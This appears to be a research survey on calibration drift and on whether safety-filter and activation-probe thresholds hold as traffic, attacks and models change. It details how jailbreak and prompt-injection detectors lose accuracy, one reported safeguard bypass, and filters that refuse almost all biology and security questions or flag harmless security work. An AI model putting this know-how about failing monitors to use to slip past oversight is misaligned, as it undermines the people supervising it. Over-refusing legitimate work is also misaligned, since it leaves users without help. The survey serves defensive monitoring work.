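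A large study of image classification was more favourable to recalibration. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks, including reading mammograms and identifying animals in photographs. The test images came from other places, scanners or populations, not from later dates. The best recalibration methods still improved on the raw probabilities. Adding unrelated pictures of textures to the fitting data, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images, helped most. Temperature scaling with this addition did at least as well as a method designed for changed data.

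On several of the eight tasks, the corrections that worked best on changed images gave worse calibration on familiar ones. When the predictions of several models were averaged, adding the texture pictures often made calibration worse on the changed images too. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary temperature scaling of each model before averaging. A developer can't assume that a correction that is robust for one model will suit a combination of models.

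In *Split the Labor*, Wu (2026) describes a system that reads documents about an ongoing case as they arrive and predicts whether the case will succeed or fail within a given period. Isotonic regression fitted to the training period lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of ranking quality, by 0.009 on the later test period. Wu attributes the drop to a change in the base rate.

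The number doesn't establish that explanation. An isotonic map can change a ranking only by creating ties, so if Wu applied it to the same scores that were ranked, the loss must come from those ties, which could occur without any drift. Wu reports no ECE, so the probabilities may have become better or worse. The system did have a calibration problem, since one group of cases with a predicted chance of 2% had an actual rate of 9%. But Wu tried only one method, fitted it to the model's own training data, and did not repeat the test with more recent data. Wu appropriately concludes only that this correction, fitted across this change, did not help.

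### Corrections that lasted

Some medical prediction models have been tracked long enough to show drift over years. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports how EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland, starting in 2001. That year, the model predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The article also describes models that predict kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals, developed on patients from 2003. They increasingly overestimated the risk over the years to 2012, while their AUROC stayed at about 0.75.

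Steady drift of this kind is easy to correct. A correction fitted at the start of the EuroSCORE data would have subtracted 1.5 percentage points. By the end, the overestimate was 4.8 points, so the old correction would have left a large error of 3.3 points, though still a smaller one than with no correction.

The clearest comparison comes from *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, which used simulated patients. When the event rate stayed constant, the updated models ended up with worse calibration than the model left alone. When the rate rose or fell steadily, the untouched model's average error grew at every step, and updating helped. Updating always adds some error because each new fit relies on a limited sample, so it improves predictions only when it removes more error from drift than it adds.

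Real patient data often meet that condition. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every updating strategy it tested worked better than leaving the model unchanged. Simple recalibration beat the other strategies when the researchers updated most often and used the most recent data, and its performance changed little with the updating interval or the length of the data window. Refitting the whole model often needed far more patients to do about as well. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* covers COVID-19 patients in New York, whose survival and treatment changed quickly. The researchers checked calibration on the latest 2,000 patients and updated the models when the error passed a limit, and the updated models always outperformed the originals.

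*A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an ECE between 0.071 and 0.081 for three kinds of model on later loans, roughly ten times the errors in the click data. Recalibrating with the later loans' own outcomes cut the ECE by 64% to 93%. No lender could have done this in time, but a simple map would have been enough if the right labels had existed. A lender can instead use labels from the previous period, as in the isotonic policy that *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) describes.

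### Learned corrections to forecasts

Some corrections use more information than the original score. In *When Do Corrective Features Help?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with large pretrained models that forecast quantities such as shop sales. They left each forecaster unchanged and trained a small model to correct its forecasts, using features that a search program and a language model had proposed. For electricity prices, one useful feature was the forecast supply of renewable power divided by forecast demand.

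To test whether such features last, they took features selected in one period and reused them in a later one. In 30 comparisons on two datasets, the median error was only 0.2% higher than with features selected for the later period itself. Skipping a period raised the median gap to only 1.7%. But in seven of the 30 comparisons the error was more than 15% higher, and in the worst case it almost tripled. Five of those seven involved electricity prices.

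This is weaker evidence that patches last than the median suggests. Wang and colleagues kept the old choice of features but refitted the small correcting model in each later period. The corrector with the old features also beat one with just the basic inputs, such as forecast electricity demand, in only 12 of the 30 comparisons. It did worse in 12 and the same in six.

In the paper's main results, the full method increased the error in seven of the 36 combinations of dataset and forecaster run with a single seed. The largest increase, from 23.6% to 31.1%, occurred with a forecaster that was already among the most accurate on its dataset. The method can leave forecasts uncorrected if no correction helps on validation data, but that safeguard did not prevent these increases. The method reduced error most where the original forecaster was poor.

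Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back, Correct Forward*, correct forecasts with the forecaster's own recent mistakes. When a new observation arrives, it reveals the errors of several earlier forecasts, some made one step ahead and others many steps ahead. Their method learns how such a set of errors has related to the errors that followed, then uses this relation to propose a correction q for the next forecast. It scales the proposal by

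α = Σ (q × e) / Σ q², limited to the range 0 to 1

where e is the error that actually occurred and the sums run over a checking period later than the data used to fit the relation. If the true errors were always half the size of the proposed corrections, α would be 0.5. If the corrections pointed the wrong way overall, α would be zero and the method would leave the forecast alone.

The method improved between 68 and 80 of 92 forecasting tasks, depending on which of five pretrained forecasters it corrected, so between 13% and 26% of tasks did not improve. In a separate experiment on weather data, adding the latest errors directly to the next forecast raised the mean squared error by 63%, from 0.195 to 0.317. Using the learned relation instead lowered it to 0.166, and adding the scaling lowered it further to 0.161.

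The best window again depended on the problem. Across three forecasters and four datasets, a relation learned from only a recent window raised the error by 7%, while one learned from all past errors lowered it by 10%. Yang and colleagues note that a relation learned from all past errors would be slow to adjust to a sudden change. Their result and the click data are both evidence against simply using the most recent data. In the comparison of clinical models, the length of the window made little difference to recalibration.

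### What separates the successes from the failures

Corrections helped most reliably when the model kept erring in the same direction. EuroSCORE overestimated risk at the start of a decade and overestimated it by more at the end. In the click data, the logistic regression's average prediction at the first origin went from 0.8 percentage points too low to 0.3 too high within two days. A correction applied one day late can therefore work well for errors like EuroSCORE's and badly for errors like those in the click data, even when it is fitted to a million examples.

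Recalibration can improve a model more when its error is large, but it can still fail. Wang and colleagues found the largest gains for weak forecasters, and in the simulated patient data, updating a model that needed no correction made it worse. But in the click data, recalibration sometimes made predictions worse even at an ECE of 0.0108, close to the highest that Liu recorded.

The checks also differed in what they measured. Liu's gate measured how wrong the model was during the fitting hours, which gave little information about whether the correction would work the next day. Yang and colleagues' method scales its corrections according to how well earlier ones matched errors that came after their fitting data. This tests the correction directly, although it assumes that the next period will resemble the checking period. Liu did not try such a gate, so the click data can't show whether it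 would have prevented the backfires.

All these methods need a steady supply of true outcomes. Websites record clicks within moments and hospitals record every death, but someone has to judge whether a prompt was harmful. A company that labels only the prompts its filter has blocked will learn about false alarms but almost nothing about the attacks the filter missed. It could then fit a correction that looks accurate on the labelled data but makes the filter even less likely to block the kinds of attack it already misses.

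## Do safety-filter thresholds hold as traffic and attacks change?

Unlike data on clicks and hospital deaths, collections of attacks on chatbots rarely include dates, so few researchers have been able to train a safety filter on one month's prompts and test it on later ones. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) did this in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* for jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Most other researchers set a threshold on one dataset and measure its error rates on another. This can stand in for the passage of time, but two datasets may differ far more than traffic does between January and July. In all of these studies, the model behind the filter stays the same and only the inputs change.

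### Ten months of dated prompts

Piet and colleagues collected 19,650 benign prompts and about 3,900 jailbreaks from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat and are dated by when people typed them. To find jailbreaks among them, the researchers had a language model answer every prompt and ran the answers through OpenAI's moderation tool. They then read the 1,200 prompts whose answers the tool flagged and found 54.

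About 900 more jailbreaks come from dated posts on Reddit, Discord and two prompt-sharing sites. An earlier project had labelled these posts, but its labels were too unreliable to train a detector. Piet and colleagues relabelled the posts, mostly by hand, and kept about a third.

They simulated the remaining 3,000 using JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on jailbreaks. The researchers recovered the votes from 188 archived copies of the site. For each day, they drew ten of its 76 usable jailbreaks at random, favouring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest. They describe the whole collection as "timestamped real user interactions", which is accurate for the benign prompts but for very few of the attacks, because most of the attack dates reflect popularity on one website.

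The researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month's labelled prompts and left it unchanged for the remaining nine months. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks it caught fell from 99.8% to 94.5% by the last month, so the share it missed grew more than 25-fold.

These figures show how well the detector separated attacks from benign prompts, but not how a frozen threshold would have behaved. To compute a TPR at a set FPR, a researcher moves the threshold until 0.1% of the benign test prompts lie above it, then counts the attacks above it. A threshold fixed in March might have had a different FPR in December. Piet and colleagues also plotted both error rates of the frozen detector over time and noted a rise only in misses. But with about 2,000 benign prompts a month, an FPR of 0.1% is about two false positives, so the data could hardly show a modest change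 in that rate.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports the missing test for malware detection. A threshold set for a false-positive rate of 0.1% produced rates of 0.35% and 0.62% in two later months, while AUROC stayed above 0.998.

### What self-training recovered

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector on its own labels. Each week, the current version labelled that week's prompts, and the researchers retrained it on all the prompts so far, treating those labels as correct. This detector received no new human labels after the first month. For comparison, they also retrained a detector every week on the true labels.

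| Detector | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen after the first month | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on true labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, self-training cut the miss rate over the whole period from 4.2% to 0.3%, as much as using the true labels did. Retraining once a month worked equally well in the last month of data. The frozen detector's figures have a margin of ±2 percentage points across ten training runs, so the benefit is clearer at a false-positive rate of 0.1% than at 1%.

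The benefit of self-training depended on how much labelled data the detector started with. When it started with only one week of labelled data, self-training lowered the TPR at an FPR of 1%. The frozen version had a TPR of 98.0%, while the versions retrained every week, every month and every two months had TPRs of 97.5%, 96.7% and 96.3%. At an FPR of 0.3%, however, weekly self-training raised the TPR from 95.5% to 97.3%. The researchers ran these comparisons only once, and the differences are small.

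A design that takes less compute to train had a similar problem. It kept the language model's weights fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, which is close to how a probe works. Weekly retraining on true labels raised the classifier's TPR at an FPR of 1% from 96.4% to 99.9%, but retraining on its own labels lowered it to 95.6%. The benefit of self-training therefore may not carry over from a fully retrained filter to a small patch.

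Piet and colleagues attribute the success of self-training to slow drift. The simulation probably contributed too, since it drew 3,000 attacks from only 76 jailbreaks, so a detector retrained in June would already have seen many of the jailbreaks used in July. On two families of machine-generated attacks absent from the data, the self-trained detector caught only 12% and 9% of the prompts. A separate check, which tests whether a suspicious prompt makes a model answer other harmful requests, caught 59% and 40%. The study also assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector, so a filter that people are actively trying to evade may decay faster than the study found.

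### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured how the FPR itself changed when they switched datasets. They tested three published detectors that use a language model's internal signals (MTK, GradSafe and HiddenDetect), a linear probe, and a simple filter based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. They ran each one with four open chat models. They set the thresholds for a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, then measured the FPR on 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users.

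| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

The false-positive rate (FPR) exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 cases, and also in 19 of 20 on real-user prompts from WildChat. Because a threshold estimated from 200 prompts is imprecise, chance alone could raise the actual rate to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates in the table are higher than that. When MTK's threshold was set on an equally small sample from ToxicChat, the FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number of prompts.

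This is partly because Dolly prompts had also been used as examples of benign text in building MTK and the probe. Both detectors gave other Dolly prompts unusually low scores, which lowered the threshold.

Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat, though still not exactly. A developer who already sets thresholds on real traffic should therefore see smaller errors than those in the table. The table is a better guide to the errors caused by setting thresholds on the wrong prompts than to those caused by several months of drift.

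Resetting the thresholds on ToxicChat brought the FPRs back to about 5%, but detection fell. For the linear probe, the average TPR over twelve families of jailbreaks dropped from 95.4% to 70.5% on Llama-2 and from 76.5% to 40.3% on Vicuna. The original threshold had caught many of the jailbreaks only because it was low enough to block many harmless prompts too. With a target FPR of 1%, none of the detectors that use the model's internal signals had an average TPR above 41.6%.

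Detection can also change abruptly within a family, which the averages don't show. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of one family at an FPR of 5.4% and all of it at an FPR of 7.6%. Its AUROC for that family was 0.942. When attack scores cluster near the threshold, a small shift can take a filter from catching almost all of the attacks to almost none, so a single TPR measured before launch may not hold.

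Updating a detector to catch an attack it missed can also weaken it against other attacks. MTK scores each prompt by comparing it with a bank of 1,600 examples. The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious examples with ones resembling an attack family that MTK had missed on Llama-3. The true-positive rate for that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered both rates, from 43.8% to 32.4% for the targeted family and from 47.2% to 9.5% for the others. A developer who updates a filter after a new attack therefore needs to test it again on the old ones.

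### When a new threshold is enough

A filter whose false positive rate (FPR) has drifted may only need a new threshold, or it may no longer rank attacks above benign inputs. To try to separate the two problems, Biswas set thresholds for an FPR of 1% on 399 short benign prompts, then applied them to 778 benign documents, such as emails, and 150 documents containing hidden instructions that take over the model's task. The detectors were ProtectAI-v2, two sizes of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2, and a general language model asked to judge whether each input contained an attack.

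| Detector | FPR with the frozen threshold | TPR with the frozen threshold | AUROC | TPR after resetting to 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 39.7% | 30.7% | 0.424 | 0.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 14.5% | 30.7% | 0.625 | 4.0% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 2.7% | 3.3% | 0.585 | 0% |
| Language-model judge | 0.1% | 19.5% | 0.909 | not tested |

Resetting the threshold on the harmless documents returned the three classifiers to a 1% FPR, but they then caught almost no attacks, so they need retraining. ProtectAI-v2 generally scored documents with hidden instructions lower than harmless ones, which is why its AUROC is below 0.5. Its frozen threshold had caught 31% of the attacks only because it also blocked 40% of harmless documents.

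Biswas concludes that the language-model judge needs only a new threshold, because its AUROC is still high. The current threshold is too strict, with an FPR of 0.1% against a target of 1%. But a high AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at a low FPR. If the judge's scores for attacks and for benign inputs were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, an AUROC of 0.909 would put their means 1.89 standard deviations apart. A threshold with an FPR of 1% would then catch about 33% of the attacks, and one with an FPR of 5% about 60%. Both are better than 19.5%, but would still miss many attacks. Detection with the real scores could be higher or lower, and Tehabsim and colleagues found several families where it was far below what the same normal calculation predicts.

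The larger Prompt-Guard-2 model is a more convincing case for a new threshold. On a separate set of jailbreaks, it caught 99% of attacks but also flagged 16.6% of benign prompts, against a target of 1%. Its AUROC was 0.993, meaning it still ranked attacks above benign prompts almost every time, so a higher threshold should remove most of the false alarms while still catching most attacks.

*SpecGuard* (2026) reports the same pattern for a detector of backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. The detector's average score on clean inputs ranged from 0.68 for summarisation prompts to 0.83 for mathematics problems, so a threshold fitted to one kind of work would be wrong for another. AUROC was at least 0.965 on chat, mathematics and code, and 0.874 on summarisation. *SpecGuard* recommends setting the threshold on traffic typical of each deployment instead of training a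 new detector for every dataset.

The benign data used to set a threshold can matter as much as the choice of detector. Biswas set ProtectAI-v2's threshold for a 1% false positive rate on each of four benign sets, then tested each threshold on the same 263 direct attacks. The true positive rate ranged from 5% to 45%.

Measuring how unfamiliar the new inputs looked did little to help predict which filters would fail. Biswas trained a classifier to distinguish the original attacks from those in each new dataset. It did so almost perfectly every time, including for the jailbreaks, even though all three released classifiers still caught at least 86% of those.

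These tests resemble a change in the product, such as a chatbot that starts reading its users' email, more than a gradual change in what people type. Product changes like this happen on a particular date, so an operator who kept the old threshold could see failures of this size immediately. The tests don't measure how quickly the same filter would get worse if the product stayed the same.

### Security questions and rare attacks

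Harmless questions about security are particularly hard for these filters. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven prompt-injection detectors, three of which they trained themselves on 27,093 prompts. For those three, they chose the threshold that maximised F1, which combines TPR and precision (the share of flags that are correct), rather than setting a target FPR.

Their most accurate detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, had an F1 above 0.98 on held-out prompts from the same sources as its training data, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. It wrongly flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts from public collections that covered subjects such as security and system instructions. Both rates are for a threshold of 0.5. With the threshold tuned for F1, the detector still flagged about 33% of the 872 prompts. Two general safety filters flagged 15% and 18% of a larger set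 of such prompts, but they caught fewer than half of the injection attacks in the main test.

Shire and Kim tried every threshold between 0 and 1 for the DeBERTa detector, and none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and an FPR of at most 10% on the 872 prompts. The lowest FPR that kept F1 high enough was 22.6%. In one training run, about a third of the security-related prompts scored above 0.9, where real attacks also score. Temperature scaling halved the detector's ECE but didn't change its FPR on these prompts, because it doesn't move scores from one side of 0.5 to the other.

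They then added 419 harmless security-related prompts to the training data and retrained two of the detectors. The table shows their false positive rates before and after retraining.

| Benign test prompts | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 written by the researchers | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| 872 from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

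The correction looked almost perfect on the 600 prompts the researchers wrote, which closely resembled the new training examples. It did not improve DeBERTa's results on prompts from public collections, and DistilBERT's improvement on those prompts varied too much across training runs to be certain. A developer who tested only on prompts like the added ones would have wrongly concluded that the correction had solved the problem.

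A filter's FPR can therefore rise when harmless users start asking about different things, even if attackers do nothing new. Suppose security-related prompts grow from 1% to 10% of benign traffic, while the FPR stays at 1.2% for ordinary prompts and 31.4% for security-related ones. The overall FPR rises from 1.5% to 4.2%. The traffic shares are invented, but a new group of business customers or a news story about a cyberattack could cause such a change.

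Shire and Kim also calculated how precision falls as attacks become rarer. The DeBERTa detector's precision is 0.893 with 90 benign prompts for every 10 attacks, but 0.070 with 999 benign prompts for every attack. DistilBERT's falls from 0.813 to 0.038. They got these figures by applying the base-rate arithmetic already described to fixed error rates, not by observing traffic. Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of attacks than real traffic, so precision measured on them is usually too high.

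### Filters changed after launch

AI companies have their own timestamped traffic, and their 2026 announcements show that they change filters soon after release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and the US government imposed export controls on 12 June after learning of their report. Anthropic suspended the model, trained a new classifier to block the reported method, and restored access on 1 July.

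Anthropic says the new classifier blocks that method in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company gives no figure for the extra false alarms. The classifier was trained to stop this attack, so the 99% doesn't measure how it would do against the next one. The weakness also existed at launch, three days before the controls, so this was a case of someone finding a gap in the filter rather than the filter decaying as traffic gradually changed.

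Anthropic says it deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a "safety margin", and that the reported method reached only low-risk behaviour inside that margin. Such a margin gives some protection against attacks whose scores drift downwards, but it causes a high false-positive rate from the first day.

In August, by contrast, Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology classifier with the retraining that cut handovers by about 85%. It checked that the new version "would still generally trigger" on harmful content, but did not publish a TPR for either version. Within two months of the relaunch, one of the model's filters had become stricter and another looser, so an FPR measured at launch would have been out of date for both.

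OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may temporarily limit access to its cyber models when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. It warns that the systems are "still being calibrated" and may flag legitimate security work. OpenAI published a similar warning about an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Neither page gives a target or actual false-positive rate.

A filter's flag rate means little without a description of the prompts tested, because the rate depends heavily on the mix of prompts. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports two outside evaluations of Fable 5 with its original filters. Artificial Analysis found that the system handed over about 8% of the tasks in its general index to a less capable model. Vals AI found that the system refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

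The closest thing to a published comparison of target and live rates is still the one for Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Those classifiers refused less production traffic than intended, whereas the thresholds that Tehabsim and colleagues set on curated prompts blocked too much. Each of Anthropic's live figures is a single rate for one system, with no monthly breakdown and no matching true-positive rate, so the figures can't show whether the threshold was holding steady or still moving.

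## Do thresholds survive an update of the model?

In the tests so far, the prompts changed but the model behind the filter stayed the same. Developers also replace the model. Replacing the model doesn't affect a filter that reads only the text of a prompt, but it can change the false-positive rate (FPR) of a probe, because a new model can produce different activations for the same prompt.

### From activations to a threshold

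Probes can work well even though they use little compute. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes detected jailbreaks about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

Shire and Kim built theirs in the usual way. They ran 4,000 labelled prompts, half of them harmful, through an open model and recorded the activations at one layer, averaged over the tokens of each prompt. Each prompt became a list of several thousand numbers. They rescaled every number by its mean and standard deviation over the training prompts, so that none would dominate merely because its values were large. Logistic regression then found a weight for each number. The score of prompt x is

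s(x) = w · z(x) + b

where z(x) is the rescaled list, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. They repeated this at every second layer and kept the layer with the highest AUROC on prompts left out of the fitting.

To set the threshold T, they scored a separate set of benign prompts and took the lowest score that at most 1% of them reached. With 1,000 benign prompts, T sits near the tenth-highest score, so a few odd prompts can move it. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how many benign samples a developer needs:

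n ≈ 4 / (r² p)

where p is the target FPR and r is the relative error that the developer will accept at about 95% confidence. Measuring a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value takes 6,400 benign samples. With 1,000, the error can reach 63% in either direction, so a filter set for 1% might really flag anything from 0.4% to 1.6%. Shire and Kim reduced this noise by splitting their benign prompts 1,000 times and averaging the results.

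The weights, the rescaling, the layer and the threshold T stay fixed when the developer installs a new model, so only the activations change. The score changes only if the activations move along the direction w, so even a large shift at right angles to w has no effect. A small shift along w can push many benign prompts over the threshold.

### How much ranking the probe loses

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how much updating a model lowers the AUROC of probes trained on the original. Duan trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, for four tasks: detecting harmful prompts, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse. Each task had at most 1,000 examples, with 30% used for testing. Duan then froze the probes and changed the models in twelve ways.

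Some of the changes used quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Others used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of extra weights (an adapter) and leaves the original weights unchanged. A developer can run the adapter beside the model or merge it into the model's weights. QLoRA trains an adapter on a quantised model. With six layers and five training runs per probe, there were 2,520 test cases.

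| Update | Test cases | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, 8-bit or 4-bit | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

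Fine-tuning often harmed the thresholds, while quantisation did almost no harm. Merging the adapter made no difference, so the damage comes from the new weights rather than from how the developer serves them. However, the 1,680 fine-tuning cases are weaker evidence than that many independent cases would be, because they come from three LoRA adapters and one QLoRA adapter per model, and the merged versions almost duplicate the unmerged ones.

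The results also varied widely between tasks. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57.1% of cases for personal information, 35.9% for harmful prompts, 21.0% for high-stakes situations and 7.9% for requests to refuse. Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow feature that fine-tuning easily displaces. One of the adapters was also trained to remove personal information from text, which probably disturbed the activations used by the personal-information probe.

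Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, followed Duan's set-up but found larger losses for refusal probes. Both studies tested refusals on XSTest, a collection of unsafe requests and safe look-alikes. After two Qwen2.5 models were fine-tuned on 256 or 512 refusal examples, ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 9.8 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100), averaged over layers. Duan's median loss on the task was about half a point, though that figure includes quantisation. How well a refusal probe holds up may therefore depend on the fine-tuning data.

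Bakker and Louizos also tried a probe that describes each prompt by its angles to a fixed set of reference prompts, measured across several layers together. It lost between 0.1 and 4.2 points after the same updates. They did not report whether the FPR changed at a fixed threshold.

New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in the 42 cases tested. The updated models therefore still represented the two kinds of prompt differently, but the old probes no longer matched the direction that separated them.

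Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, using only facts available before testing the updated model, such as the layer, the kind of update and the probe's original accuracy. For a kind of update absent from the training data, the predicted and actual losses had a rank correlation of 0.72, against 0.58 for a table of past averages. For an unseen model, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64. A developer can use these predictions to choose which probes to test first, but they improve little on the table when the model itself is new.

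Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a much worse collapse in a simulation in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a toxicity classifier on a language model's embeddings of news-site comments (lists of numbers that represent the text), then altered the embeddings artificially, without updating any model. AUROC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to about 0.50, no better than chance, while the classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. Its confidence was above 0.8 in 72% of its mistakes.

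Sahoo and colleagues describe the change that caused this as a rotation of about one degree, but their formula gives a far larger one. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the 896 numbers in an embedding of length 1. The noise has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6, which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. They also report a collapse after adding one fixed vector to every embedding, but that should move all the scores by nearly the same amount and barely affect AUROC.

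According to the paper, real updates may behave differently from simulated ones, and in Duan's tests real fine-tuning usually lowered AUROC by a few hundredths. The simulation better supports the claim that a classifier can stay confident while it fails, so average confidence is a poor way to detect failure.

### Thresholds that moved while the ranking held

Duan recorded the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which doesn't show how a frozen threshold behaves. Shire and Kim tested frozen thresholds on 16 updates between public models with up to 9 billion parameters. They also tested two of those updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases. Before each update, the threshold flagged about 1% of benign prompts.

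The false positive rate (FPR) at least doubled with the updated model in eight of the nine cases in the first phase. In the second phase, it at least doubled in two of nine cases and fell by more than half in one. The table shows nine of the 18 cases. A base model is trained only to continue text, and developers train it further to make a chat model.

| Update | Phase | FPR after ÷ FPR before | TPR before → after | AUROC before → after |
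|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 1 | 17.4 | 0.396 → 0.791 | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 1 | 6.8 | 0.413 → 0.681 | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 1 | 3.2 | 0.420 → 0.570 | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base to chat | 1 | 2.2 | 0.411 → 0.535 | 0.917 → 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1 | 1.6 | 0.371 → 0.427 | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first chat stage | 2 | 5.9 | 0.710 → 0.898 | 0.973 → 0.976 |
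| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both chat | 2 | 2.3 | 0.773 → 0.839 | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | 2 | 0.9 | 0.828 → 0.814 | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.738 → 0.365 | 0.978 → 0.973 |

The largest rise was for Mistral-7B, whose FPR went from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's 17.4 is higher than the ratio of those two figures because it averages the ratios from 1,000 splits.) The TPR doubled at the same time, so an operator who tracked only the TPR would have thought the filter had improved.

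The later Mistral update had the opposite effect. The filter's TPR fell from 0.738 to 0.365, and it flagged hardly any benign prompts, so users would have had little reason to complain. The update also changed two settings for handling long texts, and Shire and Kim could not separate the effect of these settings from that of the new weights.

Neither failure showed up in AUROC, which changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 cases. Under Duan's criteria, none of the probes needed attention. As in the earlier example, shifting the scores of benign and harmful prompts by the same amount leaves their order, and therefore AUROC, unchanged.

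The count of ten doublings is uncertain because, in four of those cases, the range of ratios across the 1,000 splits includes values below two. The count falls to five of the 18 cases when thresholds are set for a 5% FPR. This fits what happens with normal curves, where the same shift multiplies a low FPR by more than a high one. Even with the 5% target, the first Mistral update multiplied the FPR by about five.

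The two phases differed in too many ways to show that turning a base model into a chat model ruins a probe while later updates are mostly safe. In the first phase, six of the seven updates turned a base model into a chat model, and Shire and Kim gave both models the bare text of each prompt. The second phase consisted mainly of updates between chat models, which received each prompt in standard chat formatting. The prompt collections and the rules for choosing the updates also differed. Any of these differences could account for the lower count in the second phase.

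An update's effect on the FPR depends heavily on how the probe reads the prompt. In the second phase, Shire and Kim averaged activations over the user's message, and the update from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 chat doubled the FPR. When they instead read only the last position of the formatted prompt, that update at least halved the FPR, and none of the nine updates doubled it. They also changed the layer, so the reading position may not be the only cause.

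Some outside evidence supports the idea that later updates do less harm. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous concurrent study of two other model families. It kept a threshold set for a 5% FPR and found that the FPR changed less when the starting model had already been through chat training. In Shire and Kim's own data, the last two training steps of OLMo-2 and of Tulu-3 multiplied the FPR by between 0.8 and 1.1.

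To isolate the effect of the training data, Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral-7B model on general instructions and, separately, on safety examples, using LoRA and the same number of steps. After 25 steps, the FPR at the worst layer was 1.6% with the general data and 21% with the safety data. Longer training did not make the damage worse. They ran each version only once, but an update meant to make a model safer may be the one most likely to disrupt its probe. Shire and Kim interpret the result to mean that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side that the probe treats as harmful.

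AUROC fell by a median of 0.009 in these fine-tuned models, compared with 0.037 in Duan's LoRA cases. Shire and Kim do not explain the difference, but the choice of layer may account for part of it. They report the drop at the layer where the probe originally worked best, whereas Duan pooled six layers. In Shire and Kim's first-phase updates, AUROC fell by up to 0.106 at other layers.

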